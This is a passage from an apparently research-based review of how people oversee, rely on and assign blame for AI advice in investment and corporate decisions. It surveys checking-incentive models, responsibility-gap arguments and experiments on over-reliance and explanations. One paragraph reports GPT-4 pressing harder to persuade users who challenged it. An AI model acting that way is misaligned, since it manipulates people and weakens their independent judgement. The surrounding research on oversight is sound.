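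For a given amount of checking, a worker's payoff changes linearly with how much she delegates, so she does best by delegating everything or nothing. Near the tipping point between the two, a tiny difference in ability can change which she chooses. The table shows the formulas' results, using Huang and colleagues' default settings, for two workers who are equally efficient at the task itself (0.75 on the model's scale) and an AI that succeeds 65% of the time.

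| | Checking ability 0.25 | Checking ability 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| Way of working | Does the task herself | Delegates it and checks |
| Checking effort (0 to 1) | 0 | 0.57 |
| Chance of success | 75% | 71% |
| Value to the worker | 3.25 | 3.27 |
| Value to the organisation | 7.1 | 6.3 |

The slightly better checker gains almost nothing by delegating, while the organisation loses a lot and she falls below its minimum standard of 6.4. She checks well enough to benefit from delegating, but not well enough to make up for the AI's errors. A better AI can also make results worse. If its success rate rises to 70%, the worker with a checking ability of 0.25 starts delegating too, and her success rate drops from 75% to 73%. People who are much better at checking improve their results with AI, so it widens the differences between workers.

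The sharp jump comes partly from the straight-line assumption. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises faster the more a worker delegates, some workers delegate only part of their work and the transition becomes smoother, although weak checkers still delegate too much. The model also hasn't been properly tested against real data. Huang and colleagues use 38 cases from one clinician to show how such data could supply the model's inputs. The clinician was right in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with AI help, while the AI alone was right in 14. The help cut the time per case by about a third.

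A simpler calculation, which comes from none of these papers, illustrates the same conflict. A reviewer who cares only about the consequences for herself will check an AI's work if:

probability of an error × chance of catching it × personal cost of missing it > cost of checking

Suppose the AI makes a serious error 5% of the time, and a reviewer who checks its work would catch 80% of those errors. Checking takes £2,000 worth of her time, and missing an error would cost her £20,000 in lost pay and prospects. Her expected gain from checking is 0.05 × 0.80 × £20,000 = £800, which is less than £2,000, so she doesn't check. If the same error would cost the organisation £1 million, its expected gain from the check is £40,000, so it wants her to check.

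The reviewer would check if she stood to lose more than £50,000, or if checking cost her less than £800. Greater accuracy doesn't remove the conflict. With the other figures unchanged, she stops checking once the error rate falls below 12.5%, while the organisation wants checks until it falls below 0.25%. Sharing the blame weakens the incentive further, because if four committee members would split the £20,000 equally, each gains only £200 from checking.

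Huang and colleagues suggest rewarding checks that the organisation can observe. In the £800 example, a payment of just over £1,200 per check would be enough. But a firm can more easily see whether a reviewer opened the files than whether she thought about them, so if it pays for visible checking, it may get completed forms rather than careful review.

### Looking skilled and playing safe

A manager may also override an AI to appear skilled, even when he knows its advice is better than his own judgement. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) shows this with a model. A worker forecasts one of two outcomes, such as whether an investment will pay off, and his boss sees both his forecast and an algorithm's. Half the workers are more accurate than the algorithm and half are less accurate, and only the worker knows which kind he is. The firm would do best if the less accurate workers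 always followed the algorithm. But then overriding it would signal skill, so the less accurate workers would start overriding it too. In the equilibrium where forecasts still reveal something about skill, the less accurate workers override the algorithm some of the time.

In Weitzner's numerical example, the weaker workers are right 55% of the time, the algorithm 60% and the stronger workers 62%. If everyone used the algorithm sensibly, forecasts would be right 61% of the time. In equilibrium, weaker workers who disagree with the algorithm follow it only about 1.5% of the time. Overall accuracy is then 58.5%, which is lower than the algorithm would achieve alone and almost the same as the workers would achieve without it.

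Overriding becomes less common as the algorithm gets more accurate. Weitzner also expects the problem to be small where decisions are frequent, because the boss soon learns who is skilled. The problem should therefore matter more for company treasurers and capital committees than for traders. However, the boss in the model always finds out what happened, whereas a company never learns how a factory it rejected would have performed. In *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025), safe advice provides no evidence about the adviser's ability, so advisers hold back some risky recommendations that would be worth making. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, 2025) also finds that reputation can make experts more cautious when risky proposals are more likely to go ahead if the expert already has a good name.

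A firm could remove the motive to show off by hiding the AI's advice from the boss. Weitzner doubts that this would work, since the people who maintain the algorithm need to see its output and the firm wants to learn about its staff. Hiding the advice would also weaken accountability, because nobody could later compare it with the decision. Robeco suggests recording what the analyst changed in an AI's memo, which makes that comparison possible but may also give her a reason to make changes.

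The opposite pressure appears in McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. They assume that an error costs a person more if they made it against an algorithm's recommendation, perhaps because it triggers an audit or is simply harder to live with. For example, suppose that missing a good investment costs the firm 1 and making a bad one costs it 3. The firm wants the manager to invest whenever the chance of failure is at most 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. Now add a personal penalty of 2 for any error made against the AI's advice:

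- If the AI advises against the investment, the manager goes ahead only when the chance of failure is at most 1/(1 + 3 + 2), or 17%.
- If the AI recommends it, he goes ahead when the chance of failure is as high as (1 + 2)/(1 + 3 + 2), or 50%.

These are the manager's own estimates after he has taken the AI's recommendation into account. When he estimates a 40% chance of failure, he follows a recommendation he believes is bad for the firm. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should sometimes withhold its recommendation in borderline cases, so people use their own information.

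Managers protected themselves in similar ways before AI. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. Moreno de Barreda (2011) calls this sharing the blame in the lecture slides *Reputational Herding*. A manager whose competitors all use the same AI model could get similar protection by following its advice.

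Whether an analyst overrides the AI or follows it probably depends on who is judging her. A chief investment officer deciding whether to keep her may ask what she adds to the software, which encourages her to override it. After a loss, a compliance officer is more likely to ask why she ignored the software's warning. An analyst who expects both questions could override the AI on small decisions and follow it on large ones.

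### A client, a manager and an AI

Someone also has to set the AI's objective. In *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026) model a client who delegates to a wealth manager, who in turn delegates to an AI. The manager is therefore the client's agent and the AI's principal. The AI in the model has no interests of its own and pursues the objective it receives.

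The agent in Aghion and Tirole's model often knows more than the principal, but in private wealth management the AI may know less than either human about the client's circumstances. Kurz and colleagues give the example of an entrepreneur with €4 million to invest who may have to make a large payment within a year. If the payment is €0.2 million, the best portfolio keeps €1.2 million in liquid assets. If the payment is €1.8 million, that portfolio leaves him short of cash. An AI that doesn't know about the payment can't choose correctly in both cases, however capable it is, unless it or the manager asks the client.

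They trace a bad recommendation to three sources. The client may have left something out (disclosure), the manager may have given the AI the wrong instructions (translation), or the AI may have departed from its instructions (execution). To measure how much each source contributed, they compare four choices: the best one given full information, the best one given what the client disclosed, the best one given the manager's instructions, and the one the AI made. This breakdown helps an accountability forum decide whom to question.

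Their simulation covers eight decisions for four invented clients, with real exchange rates and government bond yields. In the tests of faulty instructions, the software followed what it received exactly:

- When the instructions left out a client's debts, two of the eight choices broke the client's requirement to hold enough cash.
- When they left out the manager's costs and capacity, two choices needed more supervision than the firm could provide.
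- When they gave the client's interests too little weight, four choices changed, and all four still complied with every rule.

Rule-based compliance checks would probably miss the third kind of error, in which even the correct weights can mislead a reader. One client's mandate put 85% of the weight on the client's outcome and 15% on the manager's. But the model measured the client's outcome in units of 10% of the client's wealth and the manager's in units of 1%, so one euro for the manager counted as much as €1.76 for the client. The AI chose a service that was €2,264 worse for the client than the best available and €10,381 better for the manager. It made this kind of trade-off in six of the eight decisions.

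Kurz and colleagues then replaced the forecast exchange rates and yields with the actual ones for 2022, keeping their invented growth scenarios. On average, clients ended up €77,967 worse off than with a service that held cash, while managers earned €8,816 more. The chosen services had all met their benchmarks on the forecasts available at the time, and the managers' income did not depend on the market.

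The simulation can show that an obedient AI may produce bad results and where the fault would lie. Because its clients and objectives are invented, it can't show how often real managers give bad instructions, or whether making them write down these trade-offs would help clients.

### Whether anyone is responsible

These models trace a bad result to choices made by identifiable people. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. The argument goes roughly as follows:

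1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. A learning machine's behaviour changes with experience, in ways that its manufacturer and operator can't predict.
3. Neither of them therefore has enough control over some of the things it does.
4. So neither can be morally responsible or liable for those things.
5. Society won't realistically stop using such machines, and its traditional ideas about responsibility can't fill the gap.

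The first premise fits ordinary products quite well. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the owner couldn't have expected that. When a learning machine causes harm, the manufacturer may not have expected it either. An investment system that rewrites its own prompts over a weekend seems to fit the second premise. If it then builds a disastrous position on Monday, the engineers can say that they didn't write the new prompts, and the portfolio manager can say that she hadn't seen them.

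The obvious reply is that whoever deployed the system is responsible, because they chose to use something they couldn't fully predict. Meyer's *Doing AI* (2024) supports this by describing AI decision support as a series of human decisions about whether to use it for a particular task, how to build it and what to do with its output. In the weekend example, someone allowed the system to edit itself and someone let it trade on Monday before anyone had reviewed the changes.

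The disagreement is about how much a person must be able to predict to be responsible. If they must foresee the particular action, Matthias's conclusion follows, but so does the absurd conclusion that a portfolio manager isn't responsible for buying a share if she couldn't foresee a particular fall in its price. She is responsible because she knew the kind of risk she was taking. Similarly, people who deploy an AI should usually be responsible for its actions if they understand the kinds of mistake it could make and how large they could be.

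This doesn't close the gap completely. Suppose a firm tests its system carefully, sets sensible limits and monitors the results, but the system fails to respond to a warning that any competent analyst would have acted on. An analyst who ignored the warning would deserve blame, but nobody deserves blame for the system's failure, because deploying it was reasonable. The remaining gap is only in blame, since the firm can still be liable and the chief investment officer is still accountable. Matthias's claim that nobody can be liable is therefore harder to defend than his claim about moral responsibility. *Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) accepts that there are limits to predicting what learning machines will do, and discusses moral responsibility and liability in light of them.

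*Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents Matthias's gap as a matter of degree: the less control people have over a technology, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it. This version suits investment firms better, since a portfolio manager who approves each trade has more control than one who reads a log the next morning. Gunkel (2017) groups responses to the gap into three types. "Instrumentalism 2.0" treats machines as tools and holds people responsible for them. "Machine ethics" gives machines some moral standing of their own, which offers little to a client who wants compensation for a loss. "Hybrid responsibility" spreads responsibility across people and machines.

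Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the single "gap" is really several problems. Each has a counterpart in investment:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame for the harm, as when a carefully tested system ignores a warning.
- **Moral accountability:** people can't explain their own actions because they don't understand the system they relied on. A portfolio manager who can only repeat the AI's memo to the trustees is in this position.
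- **Public accountability:** officials can't explain to citizens a decision that they made with AI. This could affect a public pension fund or a state-owned company.
- **Active responsibility:** the people who design and use a system don't recognise or act on their duty to prevent harm. An engineer who sets the weights for choosing portfolios may never have thought of the pensioners.

The deployer reply mostly addresses the first of these. Naming a responsible executive doesn't enable the portfolio manager to explain the purchase, and it won't make the engineer think about pensioners unless the executive acts to bring that about.

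### The person who takes the blame

The opposite problem is that an organisation may find someone to blame too easily. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person protects the technology, and often the organisation that chose it.

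An approver can easily end up in that position. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues that human approval is meaningful only if the approver can examine the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and has real power to override the recommendation or refer it upwards. Otherwise approval may become a formality, and others may hold the approver responsible for something she couldn't control. The paper is about scientific research, but the same conditions suit an investment committee.

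An approver who misses an error isn't always a moral crumple zone. In the £800 example, the reviewer could probably have found the mistake but decided it wasn't worth her time. She deserves some blame, and so does the organisation that gave her so little reason to check. Suppose instead that she has one hour to review hundreds of pages of AI output, so her chance of catching the error is 2%. Even if she had to pay the whole £1 million herself, checking would save her only 0.05 × 0.02 × £1,000,000 = £1,000 on average, which is less than the £2,000 it costs. A bigger punishment wouldn't make the investment safer. The organisation would have to give her more time, better evidence or a smaller task.

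A responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone can occur in the same case. For example, the committee might blame the approver for a loss while nobody asks who configured the system.

### Predictions for experiments

Experiments can't settle who deserves blame, but they can test how people behave and whom they blame. The theories make several predictions:

- Higher personal penalties should make people check more, but only where they have a reasonable chance of finding an error.
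- People should check less as an AI becomes more accurate, even when a missed error would still cost the organisation far more than a check.
- If Huang and colleagues are right about the sharp jumps, people who are free to divide their work with an AI should mostly delegate nearly everything or nearly nothing. An even spread would count against them.
- According to Weitzner, less skilled people should override good advice more often when their boss can see it. According to McLaughlin and Spiess, people should follow advice more often, including bad advice, when errors made against it carry an extra penalty. An experiment could vary what the boss sees and what the boss punishes separately.
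- If people turn approvers into moral crumple zones, observers should blame an approver heavily even after learning that she had little control. If they instead reason as Matthias does, the total blame they assign to people should fall as the AI acts more independently.

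## Experiments on whether people still judge for themselves

People who approve an AI's recommendation can properly explain the decision only if they formed their own view of it. Researchers can test whether people do this by giving them a task with and without AI and comparing their choices. People show over-reliance if they follow bad advice that they would otherwise have rejected, and under-reliance if they ignore good advice. One cause of under-reliance is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use advice because it comes from an algorithm.

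Researchers can tell these apart only if they know whether the advice was good. That is difficult to know for investments, because a good decision can lose money and the result may take years.

### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked about 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Participants then either consulted ChatGPT or discussed the question with peers, and forecast again. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and their second forecasts were less accurate than their first. Those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate.

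The evidence about optimism is stronger than the evidence about accuracy. Each person forecast twice, so the experiment produced about 300 measurements of how a consultation changed someone's forecast. But every forecast was about Nvidia's share price, and forecasts made at the same time are all tested against the same later price, so hundreds of them can amount to very few tests of accuracy. If Nvidia had risen more sharply over the period, the optimists' forecasts could have been the more accurate ones.

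Suppose a share costs $100, and its price a month later follows a bell curve with an average of $101 and a standard deviation of $13. One group forecasts $102 on average and another forecasts $106. The first group's forecast is better, but the second group's will be closer whenever the price ends above $104, in about 41 months out of 100. Adding more forecasters for the same month wouldn't help show which group forecasts better. The researchers would need about 120 separate months, or ten years, before the first group's expected lead equalled two standard errors.

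The choice of share matters too. In *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), participants first saw a chart of Nvidia's recent share price. The researchers chose Nvidia because its shares had risen so much. Any adviser that extends past trends will be optimistic about such a share, and might be pessimistic about one that had been falling.

Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest several explanations, including ChatGPT's use of historical trends, people's deference to an apparent authority, and peers restraining each other. Comparing two groups can't separate these explanations. Their recommendation to combine AI with discussion seems sensible, but neither group did both. Still, ChatGPT and discussion moved people in opposite directions, which is a reason for an investment committee to be careful about replacing discussion with ChatGPT.

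### Screening proposals with and without reasons

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, studied a task that resembles the first screening of a company's investment proposals. The researchers randomly picked 48 of the 531 healthcare proposals submitted to MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises, and asked 228 people to advance or reject them.

Each person judged 10 to 30 proposals under two of three conditions, which the researchers assigned at random. In one condition, people worked without AI. In another, they saw whether the AI would pass or fail the proposal on each of five criteria. In the third, they also saw the AI's written reasons. The participants made 3,002 decisions in total.

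Three criteria were fairly factual, such as whether the applicants had built a prototype. The other two were matters of opinion, such as whether the proposal deserved an outside reviewer's time. The AI was GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers instructed it to pass only proposals that clearly met the criterion, because MIT Solve wanted to reject more than half of them. It recommended passing 20 of the 48.

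| | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Agreement with the AI overall | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreement when the AI recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement when it recommended rejecting on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Agreement when it recommended rejecting on a matter of opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

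People in the "no AI" condition never saw the recommendations, so that column shows how often they happened to agree with them. The recommendations clearly influenced people, but the written reasons made a significant difference only when the AI rejected a proposal on a matter of opinion, where screeners are also least able to check the reasons against facts.

More agreement with the AI may be desirable here, because the screeners were more lenient than MIT Solve wanted and following a strict AI moved them closer to the organisation's policy. To find out whether their decisions improved, the researchers had separate judges score all 48 proposals. Without AI, the proposals that screeners passed scored only 0.15 points higher for innovativeness than those they rejected. The gap was 0.37 points when the AI gave only a recommendation and 0.31 when it also gave reasons. Both kinds of help therefore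 improved the selection, but adding reasons didn't improve it further.

A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reaches the same conclusion. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the most recent version as finding that bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. In every version, adding reasons to recommendations made people more compliant without making them better at choosing, but the versions differ on whether people who saw reasons still did better than people with no AI.

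The most worrying result concerns good proposals that the AI recommended rejecting. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, says in ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that screeners overrode the AI in 80% of these cases when they saw only its recommendation, but in 40% when they also saw its reasons. The AI recommended rejecting 28 proposals, and only some of them were good, so these percentages are based on few cases. The test should be repeated with more such proposals before a firm relies on the exact figures.

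A company would have trouble noticing that it had wrongly rejected a proposal. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) points out that when committees and investment boards screen ideas, the process itself hides their failures. The experiment could detect wrongly rejected proposals because judges scored every proposal, including those the screeners had turned down. A company could do something similar by sending a sample of its rejected proposals to a second panel.

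Time pressure may explain part of the result. The screen showed a countdown of two and a half minutes, but the AI's reasons ran to about 200 words for each of the five criteria, so reading them all would take more than four minutes at a normal speed. People took about as long with AI as without it, so any time they spent on the reasons left less for the proposal.

In an eye-tracking experiment reported in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who received explanations similarly looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to be judging. They liked having explanations, but did not accept significantly more of the AI's advice or feel significantly more confident.

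In the MIT Solve experiment, screeners who clicked around a proposal more were also more likely to overrule the AI when it rejected the proposal on factual grounds and gave reasons. Careful reading may produce healthy scepticism, or some screeners may have disagreed first and then looked for support. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the researchers couldn't assign people to be careful.

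Wright describes the 228 participants as experienced evaluators, but most were not. According to Lane and colleagues, 113 were undergraduates and 43 were in a programme for students and recent graduates. The other 72 were MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates. The screeners worked alone and received course credit or $15 to $20 regardless of how well they judged. Section heads and portfolio managers have more to lose. If the theories of checking are right, this should make them check more, but they may also be more anxious to have a written justification on file.

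### When explanations help people catch errors

Explanations don't always weaken judgement. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested them on reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some participants saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw an explanation written by a language model, one written by an expert, or the AI's estimated probabilities.

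Participants were right 48.5% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer and 72.5% of the time when they also saw the language model's explanation, compared with 55.5% for expert explanations and 47% for probabilities. Compared with the AI's answer alone, the language model's explanations made people more likely to accept a correct answer (89.2% against 62.5%) and to answer correctly when the AI was wrong (47.5% against 27.5%).

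These figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so people who saw only its answer would have done better to copy it every time. They relied on it both too little and too much, ignoring too many correct answers and still following most of the wrong ones. People who saw its explanations did better than the AI alone.

The same research found a different pattern on another task. People recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors when they had its explanation and from 37.5% when they had its estimated probability of being right. In the first version of the paper, the researchers called this a "persuasion paradox". According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), they removed that phrase in August 2026, and in their revised statistics the differences in error recovery across the four kinds of support fell just short of significance (p = 0.055).

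*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a large experiment that varied how persuasive the explanations were. The explanations, persuasive or not, did not make people meaningfully more accurate than a prediction alone did. An exploratory analysis suggested that more persuasive explanations made it harder to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, but an exploratory result like this still needs to be confirmed.

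SmarterArticles suggests that explanations help when readers can check them, which fits most of these results. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can follow each step of an explanation and find a faulty one. A screener who reads that a health project lacks quality can't check that claim in the same way. The factual rejections at MIT Solve fit less well, because explanations didn't help people there either, although the countdown may have left them too little time to check.

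An investment memo mixes facts, such as the repayment date in a loan contract, with opinions, such as a claim that the company's managers are unusually capable. A portfolio manager is likely to overrate the opinions when they are written as confidently as the facts. A committee could reasonably ask for reasons when it can check them, and otherwise ask for only a rating or for arguments on both sides.

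### When people don't ask for advice

Everyone in the AI conditions at MIT Solve saw the recommendations, even if they didn't want them. *Mitigating algorithm aversion for internal investment decisions*, an FM magazine article by Tom Gubini and Svenja Marsula, describes an experiment in which people received advice only if they asked for it.

Participants played a manager at an invented company. Some chose one of three machines to buy, and others chose one of three candidates to hire. Both decisions used five comparable criteria, such as annual cost and expected length of service. Participants had five minutes to study the options and decide whether to buy advice from a real algorithm that drew on 500,000 lines of data. Their pay depended on how suitable their choice was.

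About half of the people buying a machine asked for the algorithm's advice, compared with about a fifth of those hiring an employee. Nearly 80% of those who asked said or showed that they took the advice into account. If that rate was similar for both decisions, the algorithm influenced only about 40% of the machine purchases and 16% of the hires.

An explanation brought the two groups close together, mainly by persuading more of the people who were hiring to ask for advice. It told participants that the company's management thought requesting advice was worthwhile and gave five general reasons, but it did not explain any particular recommendation. A more technical account of how the algorithm worked had less effect. Some participants may therefore have been responding to what the fictional management wanted rather than to an understanding of the tool.

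Gubini and Marsula interpret the low use of advice as aversion, but it can also be sensible not to buy advice. For example, if advice costs £1 and choosing the best option pays £10 more than choosing another, the advice is worth buying only if it raises the chance of choosing correctly by more than 10 percentage points. A participant who found the five criteria easy to compare had little reason to pay. The gap between the two decisions is harder to explain this way, since the criteria were so similar. The article gives no sample size, so the precision of these percentages is unclear.

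The contrast still applies to companies' own projects. A manager may accept an algorithm's forecast for a bottling line but resist its forecast for the team that would run it, even when the team is the bigger risk. If she never opens the team forecast, the company has a record that an AI system was available, but the system has not improved the decision.

### Executives and AI advice before ChatGPT

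*Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes* (Keding and Meissner, 2021) reports one of the earlier experiments on corporate investment. Keding and Meissner gave 150 senior executives a short written scenario about an investment in research and development. They concluded that AI advice changes what people choose and distorts how they see the results of a decision.

The same researchers described a similar task in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Same AI Advice Prompts Executives to Make Entirely Different Choices*. Executives read that an AI system for evaluating business opportunities had recommended investing in a new technology. They then said how likely they were to invest and how much they would commit. Although everyone received the same recommendation, their answers varied widely. ESCP Business School, where Meissner works, attributes the differences to the executives'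 decision-making styles.

In that task, executives only read a sentence about the AI in a fictional scenario. They couldn't question it, look at its data or learn from its earlier mistakes. The investment was also invented and had no known result, so a willingness to follow the advice can't by itself show that anyone relied on it too much. These studies are better evidence about how executives reacted to the idea of AI in about 2021 than about how they work with it now. The differences between executives may have persisted even as the technology changed, though. They also limit what a firm can promise when it says that "a human" makes the final decision, because two people can treat identical advice very differently.

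### Whether experience protects people

In the MIT Solve experiment, the AI influenced experts and non-experts about equally overall, although firms often assume that a senior person will catch what a junior one misses. However, when the AI recommended passing a proposal and gave reasons, non-experts became about 16 percentage points more likely to pass it than they were without AI, while experts became only about 3 points more likely. When the AI recommended rejection, MIT Solve's own staff and reviewers shifted their decisions about as much as the students did.

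Medical evidence is more encouraging about expertise. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that non-experts diagnosing skin cancer deferred to an AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. One possible reason is that clinicians can often find out from a biopsy whether a diagnosis was correct. People who screen early-stage proposals seldom get such feedback.

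Expertise also includes several attributes that may have different effects. In research by Camuffo and colleagues on managers who used agentic AI for strategy, education and experience had opposite effects. A firm that chooses reviewers by seniority alone may therefore not get the scrutiny it expects.

Even an expert can make a subtler mistake, which is to count the same evidence twice. Researchers at MIT found that a very capable AI won't improve a person's accuracy, and may reduce it, if the person doesn't realise that it is repeating what they already know, according to WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (2026). Suppose an analyst starts with no view of a company and, after reading its accounts, puts the chance that an investment will pay off at 70%. The AI reads the same accounts and also says 70%. If she treats its answer as independent evidence, she will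 combine the two like this:

0.7 × 0.7 / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 84%

The right answer is still 70%, because nobody has learned anything new. She hasn't deferred to the AI, and she can honestly tell the committee that she reached her own view first. But she will recommend a larger investment than the evidence supports. To avoid this, she needs to know which sources the AI used.

### What better models may change

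The MIT Solve experiment used GPT-4 Turbo, a model from early 2024, and AI has since become much better at evaluating written work. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a test in which former journal editors usually preferred AI reviews of unpublished research papers to reviews by well-paid experts. A current model would probably make fewer poor recommendations, so following it would do less harm. The optimism in the Nvidia experiment may also have been specific to the version of ChatGPT people used or to how they phrased their questions.

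AI may improve more slowly on matters of opinion. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, who judged research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Automated evaluators, including the most advanced models in the study, agreed only weakly with the scientists. The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, so this disagreement doesn't prove the models wrong. The same doubt applies to the judges' scores at MIT Solve, which are informed opinions about early projects, not a record of which succeeded.

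Developers can also change how a model responds to a sceptical user. MIT Sloan quotes Hila Lifshitz of the University of Warwick as saying that GPT-4 affirmed users at first and tried harder to persuade them when they challenged it. A portfolio manager who questioned such a system could become more convinced of its answer without receiving any new evidence. A different model might concede the point or show its data, so researchers need to retest this finding with each major release.

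Other findings concern the human reviewer. A better model doesn't give her more time to read or help her establish whether a claim about a management team is true, and it may write more persuasively. In Ayoubi's figures, the share of the AI's wrongful rejections that screeners overrode fell from 80% to 40%, so the share that got past them rose from 20% to 60%. If an AI's reasons had that effect, it would have to make only a third as many wrongful rejections for the same number to get past screeners as before.

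People may check an AI's advice less as it becomes more accurate. The HBS AI Institute describes a field experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua varied the quality of the AI help given to recruiters. The institute concludes that the combined performance of people and AI might not rise in proportion to the AI's accuracy. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports a related theoretical result by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, that motivating people to oversee AI can cost a firm more as the AI becomes more reliable.

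None of these experiments reproduces an investment committee that invests real money and answers to a client. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, came closer by working with a savings bank, and other researchers have studied whom people blame when AI advice turns out badly. A firm can still change the order in which people work without waiting for a perfect experiment. Several of the MIT Solve screeners said they would have liked to form an opinion before seeing the AI's. If an analyst first records a provisional decision and her main reason, the firm can later see whether she changed her mind and ask what persuaded her. This takes more time, and she may enter something careless because she knows the AI's answer is coming. Lane and colleagues did not test this order, although they could have done so by having their web application show the recommendation one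 screen later.

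## Experiments on who is held responsible for an error

A reviewer has more reason to look for an AI's mistakes if she expects to be held responsible for them. In 2026, two research teams reported seemingly conflicting results on how people divide responsibility for faulty work done with AI. One found that some managers accept less responsibility when an AI has the status of an employee. The other found that people assign more responsibility to someone who worked with an AI than to someone who worked with a human colleague.

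### Reviewing an "AI employee's" budget

For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) recruited managers, directors and executives in finance and human resources (HR). Three of the four researchers work for the research institute of BCG, a management consultancy. Each participant had 20 minutes to review up to five documents in which the researchers had planted errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets, and HR managers reviewed job descriptions.

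Within each field everyone saw the same documents, but the researchers randomly varied the story about who had drafted them:

- **AI tool:** the manager had drafted them with a generative AI tool that they had recently started using.
- **AI employee:** the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI that had joined the manager's team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's organisation chart.
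- **Human employee:** the drafts came from Alex, a recent hire with the same place on the chart.

To score accuracy, the researchers combined precision (P), the share of a manager's flags that marked real errors, with recall (R), the share of the errors that the manager caught:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags ten passages, seven of them correctly, her precision is 0.70, her recall is 0.35 and her score is 0.47. After the review, managers decided whether to ask for another reviewer. They also divided 100 points of accountability for the documents, mainly among themselves, their team, the organisation's leaders and the AI system.

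Among the 813 managers in the final analysis, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool had no significant effect on any main outcome. Managers caught about 41% of the errors under either label.

The striking results come from managers who had said that their organisation lists AI agents on an organisation chart or workflow chart. They made up 23% of the 1,261 managers in an earlier survey, from which the 813 came. The table shows how the labels affected these managers and the rest. The figure for each employee label is the average for the AI tool plus the label's estimated effect.

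| | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firms without AI on the chart** | | | |
| Accuracy score (F1) | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Asked for another review | 45% | 42% | 48% |
| Accountability kept by the manager | 62 | 62 | 56 |
| Accountability given to the AI | 12 | 14 | 0 |
| **Firms with AI on the chart** | | | |
| Accuracy score (F1) | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Asked for another review | 50% | 72% | 36% |
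| Accountability kept by the manager | 51 | 42 | 57 |
| Accountability given to the AI | 19 | 27 | 0 |

In firms that list AI on the organisational chart, calling the AI an "employee" lowered the accuracy score by 7 points, or 16%, and raised requests for another review by 22 points, or 44%. Managers also assigned about 9 points less accountability to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI. The pattern did not appear when they reviewed a human employee's drafts, so supervising someone else's work does not by itself explain it.

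In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles explains the result by saying that someone who finds a mistake in a spreadsheet thinks she made it, but might think Steve made it if the company called the spreadsheet Steve. One manager told the researchers that his firm wouldn't give an AI a low performance review or withhold its bonus after a mistake, but that the technology was at fault, not the human. Wiles and colleagues call this an "accountability wedge", because people assign responsibility to something nobody can impose consequences on.

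### How far to trust the subgroup

If 23% of the 813 managers worked in firms that list AI on their organisation chart, the subgroup had about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each label. With groups that small, the rise in review requests from 50% to 72% has a margin of error of about ±17 points.

The researchers also tested whether the label mattered more in these firms than in the others. Their estimates imply that chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one in review requests about 0.4% of the time. The figure is about 3% for accuracy, 6% for the accountability managers kept and 8% for the accountability they gave to the AI. Because testing several outcomes makes a chance finding more likely, a strict correction for the five main outcomes would require a figure below 1%, and only the difference in review requests meets that threshold.

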